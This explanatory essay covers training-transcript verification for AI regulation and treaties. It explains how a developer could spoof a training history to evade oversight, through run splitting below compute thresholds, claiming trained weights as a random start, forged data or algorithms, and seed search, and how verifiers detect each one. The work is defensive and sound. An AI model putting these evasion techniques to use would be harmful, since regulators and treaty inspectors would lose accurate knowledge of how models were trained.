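# Spoofed training transcripts: how a claimed training history could be false and how a verifier could tell

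## What is a training transcript, and who would ask for one?

A training transcript is a developer's record of how it trained an AI model. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings, the random seed, and copies of the model saved from the start of training to the end. People might ask for one when they have reason not to take the developer's word. For example, a regulator may want to know how much computing power was used to train a model, or a court may have to decide which of two companies trained it. Researchers call the party that trained the model and makes a claim about it the Prover, and the party that checks the claim the Verifier.

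The Prover writes the transcript, so a Prover with something to hide could hand over a spoof, a record that differs substantially from the true one but ends in the same model. A Verifier who only compared the last saved copy with the model would find nothing wrong. Researchers have worked on this problem since about 2021, first for ownership disputes and then for regulation and arms control. How a spoof might work, and how a Verifier might catch it, depends on some details of training, so those come first.

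### How training turns random numbers into a model

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for computing an output from an input. Before training, the weights are set to random values, called the initialisation. These values come from a public generator, a program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same stream, so anyone with the seed can regenerate the initialisation exactly.

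Training then changes the weights a little at a time. The developer splits the data into batches. For each batch, software computes the loss (a score for how badly the model predicts that batch) and the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up. Each weight then moves a small way in the opposite direction:

W_i = W_(i−1) − (learning rate) × (gradient of the loss on batch i, computed at W_(i−1))

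Here W_i stands for all the weights after step i, and the learning rate sets how far they move. If a single weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The next step starts from 0.48 and uses the next batch. Training a large model repeats this many thousands of times, updating billions of weights at each step.

Each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous step. The order of the data therefore matters, and computing step 7,001 requires either doing the first 7,000 steps or having a saved copy of the weights at that point. Such a copy is called a checkpoint, and the training between two neighbouring checkpoints is called a segment. The main experiment in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) trained a small GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps,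 saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 8.8 billion. Anyone with those checkpoints can redo any one of the 18 segments without redoing the others.

A Verifier who repeats a segment of training won't get exactly the same numbers, because hardware introduces tiny errors that make two runs of the same training gradually drift apart. The Verifier can therefore only check whether the result is close to the reported checkpoint.

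### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover the file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in the usual computer encoding. Changing one comma in a dataset of a trillion words would change its hash just as much.

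This makes it possible to fix something in advance without revealing it. Suppose a Prover publishes the hash of its dataset and settings in March, trains all summer, and shows the dataset to a Verifier in September. The Verifier hashes what it receives and compares. If the strings match, the Prover had settled on exactly these data by March, and in the meantime outsiders learned nothing about them. The published hash is a commitment. (If the secret is easy to guess, the Prover has to add some random characters before hashing. Otherwise a snoop could hash every likely candidate and look for the match.)

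A commitment can't show that anyone trained on the file, since a Prover could commit to one dataset and train on another. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a working system for signed training records, addresses this by having engineers submit their training jobs to a platform. The platform hashes and signs the records during training, so a Verifier can later detect any file that has changed. The Verifier still has to trust the platform to have recorded the training accurately. The system currently handles classification and regression on tables and images, which are very different from training a large language model.

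### What a transcript contains, and why the weights alone won't do

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes a transcript as {M, D, W}. M is everything needed to repeat the run apart from the data: the learning rate and other settings, the loss function, and the seed. Choi and colleagues would add the training code and perhaps details of the software and hardware. D is the sequence of data batches. W is the checkpoints, each of which may take terabytes for a large model. If the training method keeps a running memory of past gradients, as Adam does, each checkpoint must include that too.

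Inspecting a finished model doesn't reveal which data changed its weights, or for how long, because training adds thousands of small changes to the same numbers and leaves only the totals. A weight of 0.48 might be 0.50 minus 0.02, or 0.40 plus 0.08. Shavit mentions a trivial example of a false history, in which the Prover claims that the weights are just the random starting point and that no training has happened yet.

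Testing the model's behaviour gives only limited evidence of how it was trained. A model that does badly on questions about hacking may never have seen any hacking material, or its developer may have trained it to hide what it can do. *OVIG* (2026) concerns customers who pay a provider to train a model for them. It makes the general point that checks on the finished model can help settle ownership or data use, but don't by themselves establish that the provider followed the declared training process.

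The weights do constrain the history in another way. Even a fragment of a large model has millions of weights, so there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible fragments even if each weight could take only two values. The actual fragment is the nearly deterministic result of particular data, settings and a seed. Training is like a long calculation in that nobody can recover the working from the answer, but anyone who has the working can check whether it leads there. Verification depends heavily on two claims that Shavit thinks "plausible": that a Prover would find it very hard to produce a second legitimate transcript for the same weights, and that a suite of tests would expose an illegitimate one.

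### Shavit's monitoring proposal

Shavit starts from the problem that, from outside the data centre, training a model for social benefit looks just like training one for criminal misuse. The chips are the same, and only the code and data differ. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, weapons-grade uranium. The Prover might be a company under a national regulator or a state under a treaty. In this setting, it is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one who will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply.

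1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, beginning at the factory.
2. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory. (A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy is only a shard of the whole.) The full copy goes into the Prover's storage. A hash of it goes somewhere the Prover can't alter, such as memory that only the firmware can write to. The timing has to be random, since otherwise the Prover could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.
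3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read off the hashes.
4. For every hash that the inspectors find, the Prover must supply a transcript of the training that produced the snapshot. At first it supplies only hashes of the transcript, to keep its data and weights secret.
5. The two parties test the full transcript on a cluster of chips that both trust. They check that it matches the hashes, and that training as described would have led to the snapshot. If it passes, they examine it for breaches of the rules.

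The Prover has to provide transcripts for small training runs as well as large ones, because a shard without a transcript could have come from either. If the Prover refuses to cooperate, Shavit would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

If a Verifier has only a transcript and a model, the Prover chose both, and it may have trained other models that it never mentions. The snapshots add evidence that the Prover didn't choose. Each is a hash from a randomly chosen chip at a random moment, and the transcript has to be consistent with it.

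Each step blocks some way of cheating. The directory exposes hidden chips, and the physical inspection catches disabled firmware. But the first four steps achieve very little if the Prover can pass off a spoofed transcript at step 5. Shavit defines this problem and suggests some defences, but leaves secure, efficient methods to later work. There are other gaps too. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

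### Which rules a transcript could check

If the transcript is genuine, the Verifier can work out the total training compute, usually measured in FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, which for the GPT-2 run above gives 6 × 124 million × 8.8 billion, or about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The Verifier can also search the data for things like code that exploits security holes. It can use the settings and the data to find the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from ready-made examples. Because the transcript includes the weights, the Verifier can also test the model's capabilities itself.

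Rules can combine these. In Shavit's example, if a model has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning for writing code, its developer may not train it past a certain score on a certain test. A government could use such findings only to stay informed, or it could require approval before training or safety work afterward. Shavit concedes that it is unclear where to set the thresholds, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

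In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become training data. These data don't exist when training starts, so the Prover can't commit to them in advance. This weakens one of the main defences against spoofs for exactly the kind of training this rule is about.

### Who gains by lying

An appendix to Choi and colleagues' paper lists six things a Verifier might want to know, and why a Prover might lie about each.

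| What the Verifier wants to know | What a dishonest Prover stands to gain |
|---|---|
| Did training include a forbidden kind of data, such as exploit code, or images for a model declared as text-only? | Less scrutiny, because the model seems to lack an ability that it has |
| Did training use more data than declared? | Escape from oversight that begins at a compute threshold |
| Did training start from an existing model's weights? | Concealment of the earlier data and compute, or a free ride on someone else's work |
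| Does the model have a backdoor, an unlikely input that sets off forbidden behaviour? | A hidden ability, or unauthorised access to systems that the model will guard |
| Did training use at least as much data as declared? | Lower costs, or a way round data that the rules require, such as safety training |
| Did training include one particular item? | Concealment of copyrighted or carelessly chosen material |

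A developer near a compute threshold has a reason to understate the size of its training run, while one that has promised a certain amount of safety training, or that claims to own a model, has a reason to overstate it. A Prover could also skip some of the data it declared and train on undeclared data instead, so that the total still matches.

The copied starting model is perhaps the worst case. The Prover may report its own data and steps accurately, but the transcript is still badly misleading because it leaves out the training that produced most of the model's abilities. A compute limit would do little to constrain developers if they could restart the count this way whenever they liked.

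Some of the six aims are harder to achieve than others. Choi and colleagues focus on spoofs that misstate a substantial fraction of the data. They acknowledge that their tests miss small additions, and so can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The tests would help a court asking about one novel much less than a regulator asking about total compute.

### Who is asking now

Current rules rely heavily on developers' own reports. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes legislation and initiatives in the EU, the US and China under which developers document and report on their systems' capacities, and cautions that such reports do not replace outside verification. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer counts the operations and notifies the European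 Commission. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, also counted by the developer. The EU also requires documentation of the training process and the data, but neither law requires checkpoints and a data order that an outsider could replay. A developer could therefore mislead a regulator under these laws with a false figure or description, without forging a transcript.

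Treaty proposals go further. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. A Verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the Prover then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did the work, published a plain-language *Summary* (2026) that keeps both the logging and the partial re-running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists Shavit's transcripts among the ways to measure training.

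*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China limit the FLOP used in training, and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying their use. A draft treaty text, *Article IV* on the site If Anyone Builds It, would require parties to give an international inspectorate checkpoints of a monitored model on request, including the final one. Those checkpoints are part of a transcript, but the training can't be replayed from them without the data and settings.

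Scher and Thiergart think that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research before they could work, so it is unlikely that any government already requires replayable transcripts. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similarly conditional view. They want states to be able to confirm that a model was trained as its developer claims, but the problems they list as still unsolved in 2025 include how to test for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

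Political interest has grown since. After a summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). That is still very far from inspecting each other's training runs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, considers how the two countries might turn shared aims into checkable claims. It describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

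The hardware firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in the demand for them. Amodo wants the tools to verify, among other claims, that training is following agreed code and data, which is the kind of claim a transcript is meant to support. It is building a pilot system for repeating computations on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips.

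## What makes a transcript false, and how hard must it be to fake?

How hard a transcript must be to fake depends on who might want to fake it. A thief who wants credit for someone else's model will give up if the forgery costs as much as training, but a government hiding a military project might pay several times that. Researchers have defined the problem in three ways, with different cheaters in mind.

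### From thieves to developers

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) aims to settle disputes over stolen models, where only the owner has a record of the training. The paper assumes that the thief has the final weights, the model's design, the settings and the whole dataset, but not the randomness of the original run, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches.

In Proof-of-Learning, whether a forgery counts as a spoof depends on its cost. If C_T is the cost of honest training, C_V the cost of checking the record and C_A the cost of forging one, a good scheme should on average have

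C_V ≤ C_T ≤ C_A

A thief can always produce a record by repeating the whole training. Jia and colleagues call this an "honest spoof" and accept it because it saves the thief no work. They want to rule out a "dishonest" spoof, which passes the check but takes less work than the original training.

This is a sensible standard for ownership, but it's too weak for regulation, where the Prover did train the model and wants to hide how. Shavit calls the regulatory version Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and Choi and colleagues study a closely related problem, Proof-of-Training-Data. In both, the Prover knows the true training history in full and may spend more on the spoof than on the original run. Shavit gives the example of a developer willing to pay double to break a rule undetected.

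Both differences hurt the Verifier. Jia's thief has to reconstruct a training history from the final weights, whereas this Prover can take the genuine transcript and change only the incriminating parts. The compute needed to fake a transcript is also much less of a deterrent. Jia and colleagues conjecture that working backwards through training by standard numerical methods always takes at least as much compute as training. If they are right, a thief would have no reason to use those methods, but a Prover with twice the compute might. Choi and colleagues point out that any valid Proof-of-Training-Data would also serve as a Proof-of-Learning, though a valid Proof-of-Learning isn't necessarily a Proof-of-Training-Data.

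Shavit's version has two further difficulties. It covers the settings as well as the data, and the snapshot taken from a chip contains only a shard of the weights, so a Prover might try to invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit suspects that this wouldn't help much, because the invented layers would need a believable training history of their own and would have to fit the real shard throughout.

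### The definitions in symbols and in words

In Choi and colleagues' definition, an honest Prover trains on dataset D* and obtains weights W*. A valid protocol must satisfy two conditions:

Pr[Verifier accepts the true transcript] ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr[Verifier rejects a spoof] ≥ 1 − δ₂, for every computationally feasible way of making spoofs

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below 1/2. The conditions involve probabilities because hardware noise varies from run to run and the Verifier makes some choices at random. With δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.05, the Verifier would wrongly reject at most 1% of honest transcripts and miss at most 5% of spoofs. It needs both guarantees because a Verifier who accepted every transcript would have a δ₁ of zero but miss every spoof.

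Taken literally, this definition counts a transcript as a spoof if the reported dataset D differs at all from the true dataset D*, even by one comma. No efficient check could detect every such difference, so Shavit allows some tolerance. A transcript is a spoof if its data differ from the true data by at least δ₃, counted in insertions and deletions, or if its settings differ by at least δ₄. The right thresholds depend on the rule.

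Shavit also calls a protocol "J-efficient" if the check takes at most J time, and "F-hard" if no method that runs in less than F time can produce a spoof that passes. Suppose a training run took 10 million chip-hours, J is 100,000 and F is 50 million. The Verifier could then check the transcript with at most 1% of the compute used for training, while a forger would need at least five times as much compute as the training run. Proof-of-Learning requires F to be at least as high as the compute needed for honest training, whereas Shavit wants F to be as high as possible.

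As printed, Shavit's definition of F-hard excludes only methods whose spoofs pass with probability above 1 − δ₂. With δ₂ = 0.05, that would allow a spoof that passed 90% of the time. Choi and colleagues' wording would allow one that passed 5% of the time, which is presumably what Shavit intended.

Neither paper offers a protocol that provably meets its own definition. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, conclude that a provably robust check, even for the easier ownership problem, requires a better theory of how training behaves. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use the cryptographic terms completeness (honest records pass) and soundness (false records rarely pass). Under their definitions, honest records always pass, and the maximum probability that a false record passes depends on how many of its training steps are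 invalid. They assume that the software that trains the model may collude with the software that records the training.

### A cheat who would rather not be caught

Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea of a covert adversary in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They had in mind companies, institutions and politicians who would willingly cheat but can't risk the embarrassment of being caught. Against such an adversary, a protocol can aim to catch each attempt with probability at least ε, which they call the deterrence factor, instead of making cheating impossible.

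A rough calculation shows how large ε has to be. Suppose that cheating is worth G to the Prover if nobody notices and costs it L if somebody does. On average, cheating pays only if

(1 − ε) × G > ε × L

To deter spoofing, the penalty must be at least as large as the prize at ε = 1/2, and at least nine times as large at ε = 0.1. A test that catches one spoof in ten might therefore deter a company that would lose its licence, but it probably wouldn't deter a state that expected a decisive military advantage.

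Aumann and Lindell also insist that honest parties should almost never be accused, because otherwise a real cheat can blame the protocol. Verifiers of training transcripts will find this difficult, since any dishonest Prover can blame a failed check on hardware noise. Choi and colleagues would treat a failed check as strong evidence of a spoof and investigate further, for example by repeating the suspicious segment several times.

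### Uniqueness and faithfulness

Choi and colleagues split the Verifier's problem into two properties, uniqueness and faithfulness. A toy model with one weight illustrates the difference. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next number in the data. The true data are 4 then 8, so the weight goes from 0 to 2, then to 5.

Suppose the Prover wants to hide the 8. It could claim that the data were 4 and then 6, and report the true checkpoints 0, 2 and 5. A Verifier who repeats the second step starts at 2, moves halfway to 6 and gets 4. The reported checkpoint is 5, so the claim is false. This transcript lacks faithfulness, the property that the reported checkpoints follow from the reported data and settings.

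The Prover could instead claim that the data were 8 and then 6, with checkpoints 0, 4 and 5. Every step is then correct, because halfway from 0 to 8 is 4 and halfway from 4 to 6 is 5. The Verifier can repeat the whole calculation and find no error, even though this training never happened. The training procedure lacks uniqueness, the property that nobody can feasibly find a second dataset whose honest training would end in the same weights.

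It's easy to hit one target number with two data points. Matching billions of weights at once should be far harder, but that isn't guaranteed for every kind of model. Choi and colleagues mention linear models, which have only one layer. If such a model can fit its data exactly, training leads to almost the same weights from any starting point, so a Prover can alter the data slightly and still get nearly the same weights. Training a large neural network can end at many different sets of weights, but Fang and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether only one training path leads to a given set of final weights.

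Most of the lies a regulator would worry about are failures of faithfulness. If a Prover trains on both its declared data and some undeclared data, the declared data alone wouldn't have produced those checkpoints. The same is true if it skips data it claims to have used, or joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. A Verifier can look for all of these afterwards, though not always successfully. Liu and Sharma note that statistical tests like those of Choi and colleagues are poor at detecting undeclared additions.

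Uniqueness has to come mainly from rules about how the Prover may train, because a second valid history contains no mistake for a Verifier to find. For instance, if the Prover could freely choose its starting weights, it could claim to have started from the finished model. Liu and Sharma's guarantee is also about faithfulness. It limits the number of invalid steps, and the second toy history has none.

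### Why not repeat the whole run?

The obvious way to check a transcript is to repeat all the training and compare the results, but this is impractical for large models.

Repeating the training would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this routinely would need to spend as much on computing for audits as every AI developer combined. The Prover would also have to hand over its data, weights and settings, unless the training was repeated on a trusted cluster big enough to train a frontier model. The results still wouldn't match, because hardware noise builds up. When Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image classifier, the new model ended up almost as far from the original as one trained independently.

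But if computing were free, secrecy guaranteed and the hardware perfectly repeatable, a complete rerun would settle faithfulness. In the toy example, it would expose the claim of 4 and 6, but it would also confirm the claim of 8 and 6. A rerun can show that a history would have produced the model, but the Verifier wants to know whether that history actually took place.

### Forged forwards or backwards

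*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025) classifies spoofs by how the forger makes them. The forger is a thief who knows even more than Jia's forger, including the random seed, but still wants to use fewer resources than honest training would. Chang and colleagues leave out badly formed records and false starting points, which they expect a Verifier to catch beforehand.

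Forgeries can be sorted by the order in which the forger works and by what it falsifies, which gives four types. A forger working forwards chooses the data and the training algorithm, then trains the model to get checkpoints, as an honest developer would. A forger working backwards invents the checkpoints, then looks for data or an algorithm to explain them. In either case, it can use genuine data and tamper with the algorithm, or it can make up the data.

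| Type of spoof | What the Prover claims | Why a weak check accepts it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, through the algorithm | An ordinary training program produced the model from genuine data | The program really does produce the checkpoints, because it has the target weights built into it | A list of approved training algorithms |
| Backwards, through the algorithm | Genuine data and the stated settings led to the checkpoints | The settings make the data almost irrelevant, and the invented steps are small enough to pass for hardware noise | A test of whether the checkpoints depend on the data |
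| Backwards, through the data | An ordinary program led to the checkpoints, using data that the Prover keeps private | The Verifier can't repeat the training without the data | Repeating some segments with the data |
| Forwards, through the data | Training on the stated data led to the checkpoints | Every step repeats correctly | Rules that fix the starting weights and the data order |

Jia and colleagues would already require algorithms to come from an approved list. Chang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a Verifier who receives a finished program can't easily tell what it contains. They propose a single test for the types they study, based on trying to recover realistic training data from the checkpoints.

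They set aside forwards forgery through the data because a thief would run a greater risk of detection and save nothing. This is reasonable for thieves, but a Prover hiding a forbidden dataset isn't trying to save money. If it could find innocent-looking data and train on it honestly to reach the weights it already had, it would have a second valid history, as in the toy example with 8 and 6, so a regulator can't ignore this type of forgery.

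The most common regulatory worry is a real run with some of its data left out of the record. This fits the scheme less neatly but is probably closest to backwards forgery through the data, because the checkpoints exist first and the Prover then writes a list of data to go with them.

### Would secret tests deter cheating?

With no proven protocol available, Shavit suggests that Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The Prover has to commit to a transcript before it knows how the Verifier will examine it. A Prover whose spoof passes every published test might still not dare to use it, in case it fails an unpublished one.

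I think this argument has some force against a covert adversary, who needs to be confident of passing before it will cheat.

Tests rarely stay secret. In Shavit's plan, the Prover runs the checks on a cluster that both parties trust, so it would probably learn about a test the first time the Verifier used it. Aumann and Lindell argue that once detection tests are part of a cryptographic protocol, cheaters know them and may find a way around them. Fang and colleagues assume that the forger knows the Verifier's error tolerance and its method for choosing which steps to check.

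A secret test is also weak evidence. Outsiders can't measure how often it catches spoofs or how often it wrongly flags honest developers, so a state that fails it can say the test is wrong, and a court might not accept the result.

The Verifier can avoid some of these problems by publishing its method and keeping only a random choice secret. In Aumann and Lindell's main example, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. The first party knows how the check works, but if it has tampered with one copy, it has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, the chance rises to 90%. A Verifier who picks segments at random after the Prover has committed to a transcript gets similar protection, and both sides can work out the odds in advance. But neither random choices nor secret replay tests would expose a second valid history,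 because every segment of it would pass.

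## Can a prover claim that a trained checkpoint is the random starting point?

A Prover that wants to hide a training run can deny that it happened. When an inspector finds the hash of some weights on a chip, the Prover produces the weights and says they are the random initialisation of a run that is just starting. Shavit calls this false history trivial. The transcript has one checkpoint, no segments and zero declared compute, so a Verifier that can only repeat segments has nothing to repeat.

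A Verifier with the whole model could run it to expose this lie, because a model with random weights predicts no better than chance. But a chip in Shavit's scheme usually holds only a shard of the model, which can't make predictions on its own.

A subtler Prover discloses some of the training but claims that a trained checkpoint was the random starting point. Jia and colleagues describe a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps and then claims that the stolen model was a "lucky" random initialisation. A developer can do the same with its own work by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Suppose a rule applies to runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer reports a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as three runs of 4 × 10^25. The reported data are correct, and a verifier can reproduce every segment. The only false claim is that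 the second and third runs started from random weights, but it puts each reported run below the threshold.

### Testing whether the start looks random

Developers normally draw a layer's starting weights from a uniform or normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. Training soon distorts this pattern. Jia and colleagues therefore have the Verifier use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the claimed starting weights with the distribution they supposedly came from.

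For any value x, let F_n(x) be the share of the layer's n weights that are no greater than x, and let F(x) be the share that the claimed distribution predicts. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|

If the claimed distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, about 84% of the weights should be below 0.02. If only 80% are, D is at least 0.04. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability that genuine random draws would produce a gap at least this large. Chance gaps shrink as the number of weights grows, so the test can detect very small deviations in large layers. A gap of about 0.016 gives a p-value of 0.01 with 10,000 weights, while a gap of about 0.0016 gives the same p-value with a million.

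Jia and colleagues tested every layer of two image classifiers during early training, and rejected the claim of a random start if any layer had a p-value below 0.01. On average, ResNet-20 failed after 7 updates and the larger ResNet-50 after 1, out of 78,000 updates in a full run. Neither model had learned much by then. ResNet-20 classified 10.5% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 1.1%, compared with 10% and 1% for guessing. A finished model presented as a random start would therefore fail this test easily.

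Honest Provers would sometimes fail the test too. If a model has 20 layers and each has a 1% chance of failing through bad luck, at least one will fail about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20). Jia and colleagues suggest correcting for the number of tests only where the layers' starting weights aren't independent, but the problem also arises with independent layers. Dividing the 0.01 threshold by the number of layers would fix it. The Verifier would lose little ability to detect trained checkpoints, because the lowest p-value falls almost to zero within a few updates.

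The more serious weakness is that the test checks only the distribution of values in a layer, not their positions. A layer with its weights sorted from smallest to largest would pass, though it is clearly not random. Later work found that statistical tests of this kind are too loose to stop a Prover who chooses a convenient starting point.

### Regenerating the start from a seed

Shavit proposes a simple rule to prevent run splitting: every run must take its starting weights from a known generator and a short seed. Choi and colleagues build the same rule into their protocol. The Verifier runs the generator itself and compares the output with the first checkpoint. If they differ, it rejects the transcript immediately. It doesn't have to allow for the drift that builds up when it repeats training, because no training has happened yet. (The two sides do have to agree on details such as how to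 scale and round the numbers.)

Requiring the starting weights to come from a short seed is a much stronger check than testing whether they look random, because it accepts far fewer starting points. GPT-2's 124 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, have about 2^(2 billion) possible settings, and a vast number of them would pass a statistical test. A 32-bit seed can produce only 2^32 starting points, or about 4.3 billion, and the chance that a trained model happens to be one of them is negligible. The seed has to be short because, if it were as long as the model, almost any set of weights might have a seed that produces it.

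In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the Prover freely chooses a 32-bit part of the seed and derives the rest from the dataset. The free choice lets the Prover run several experiments on the same data. Choi and colleagues assume nobody can find two seeds with similar results except by trial and error. To justify this, they treat the hash function as a perfect source of randomness, which no real function is, and leave the choice of a more realistic cryptographic tool to later work.

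The rule exposes a Prover who falsely claims that no training has happened or who splits a long run, because a trained checkpoint won't match the generator's output. A Prover could still report a properly generated start and then jump to a checkpoint from a hidden run. But the first segment would be false, and a Verifier who repeated it would get a very different result.

### Could a Prover search for a convenient seed?

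A Prover could train honestly on innocent data from one random seed after another until a run happened to end near the model it needs to explain. This would give the Prover a second valid history for that model. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary neural networks. Their argument, slightly rearranged, follows.

1. Hidden units are interchangeable. A hidden layer is a row of units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. If someone reorders the units and moves their weights with them, the network computes exactly the same outputs. Three units have 6 possible orders. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 units in each of its hidden layers of this kind, and the number of orders for just one layer has more than 9,000 digits.
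2. Training preserves the order. If P is a reordering and R is training on a fixed sequence of data, then R(P(W_0)) = P(R(W_0)). Reordering the units and then training gives the same weights as training and then reordering.
3. The generator has no favourite order. It is as likely to produce P(W_0) as W_0.
4. The Prover's target, A, therefore has a huge number of reordered twins, and training from a random seed is equally likely to end near any of them.
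5. A run can't end near two twins that are far apart. Let r be the distance that the Verifier would put down to hardware noise. Suppose that a run ends at E, within r of A, and that a twin C is more than 2r from A. By the triangle inequality, |E − C| ≥ |A − C| − |E − A| > 2r − r = r. For example, if r is 1, A and C are 3 apart and the run ends 0.5 from A, it must be at least 2.5 from C.
6. If there are K twins (counting A itself), all more than 2r from each other, the K equal probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The chance of ending near A is therefore at most 1/K.

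Choi and colleagues describe the starting distribution as radially symmetric, meaning that every direction is equally likely. The uniform distributions that some developers use are not radially symmetric, but step 3 requires only that reordering the units leaves the distribution unchanged, which is true of them too.

The argument fails for some models. Linear models have no hidden units to reorder, and almost any seed could work. Choi and colleagues also describe a two-layer network whose training data cover all possible inputs, each labeled 0. Training pushes every weight to 0 from any start. Reordering zeros changes nothing, so all the twins are identical and K is 1.

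For other networks, the argument depends on Choi and colleagues' unproven assumption that K grows faster than any power of the number of weights. Not every reordering counts towards K, because swapping two units changes only those units' weights and may leave the twin close to the original. But most reorderings move nearly every unit, so K should be enormous if the units differ enough from one another. A Verifier can check this for a particular model by reordering its weights and measuring how far they move.

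K doesn't need to be astronomically large to protect the Verifier, because each attempt requires a training run. If K were only a million, the Prover would need a million runs on average, which no developer of a large model could afford. The defence would therefore hold in practice even if the assumption were badly wrong. A bigger limitation is that the argument only covers fixed training data, whereas a real Prover might be able to choose its data as well as its seed.

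### Models that honestly start from other models

Developers often start from an already trained model because this is cheaper and usually works better. Requiring a new random initialisation for every run would ban this practice. Jia and colleagues would instead require a chain of trust, in which each starting model has its own verified transcript, all the way back to a random initialisation. The Verifier keeps a record of the transcripts it has accepted, so it needs to check a popular starting model only once.

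Splitting a training run is pointless if the rule counts compute along the whole chain. The developer with three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP can still report them separately, but the last model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The Verifier is more likely to reject an honest developer when the chain is longer. If it accepts each honest transcript with probability 0.95, and errors at different links are independent, it will accept all of a three-link chain with probability 0.95^3, or about 0.86, and all of a ten-link chain with probability 0.60. To accept 95% of honest three-link chains, the Verifier would have to accept about 98.3% of honest transcripts at each link.

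Adding honest links, however carefully documented, doesn't make a false one easier to catch. If the Verifier misses 5% of spoofs, a chain with one false link has at least a 5% chance of getting past that link. Once the false transcript is in the Verifier's record, every later model that builds on it also benefits from the mistake.

Many existing models would break the chain of transcripts back to a random starting point. On model-sharing platforms, developers can name the model they started from, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that this reporting is optional and that the platforms can't verify it. A Verifier could approve certain public models as starting points, identify them by hash and add an estimate of their training compute to the total for each descendant. This would be less reliable than a full transcript, but it would let developers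 keep using open models whose makers won't provide one.

### Finding a hidden ancestor in the weights

If the Prover conceals its starting model, the final weights may still reveal it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from independent random starts, using the same interchangeability of hidden units. When a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further for some purpose), unit 17 usually still resembles the original unit 17. In two models with separate random starts, the numbering is arbitrary, so unit 17 of one has no special connection with unit 17 of the other.

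The basic test measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the original order is no more likely to score highest than any shuffled order. With 99 shuffles, it would score highest only one time in 100, so that result has a p-value of 0.01. A faster version matches each unit with the most similar one in the other model and checks whether their positions agree.

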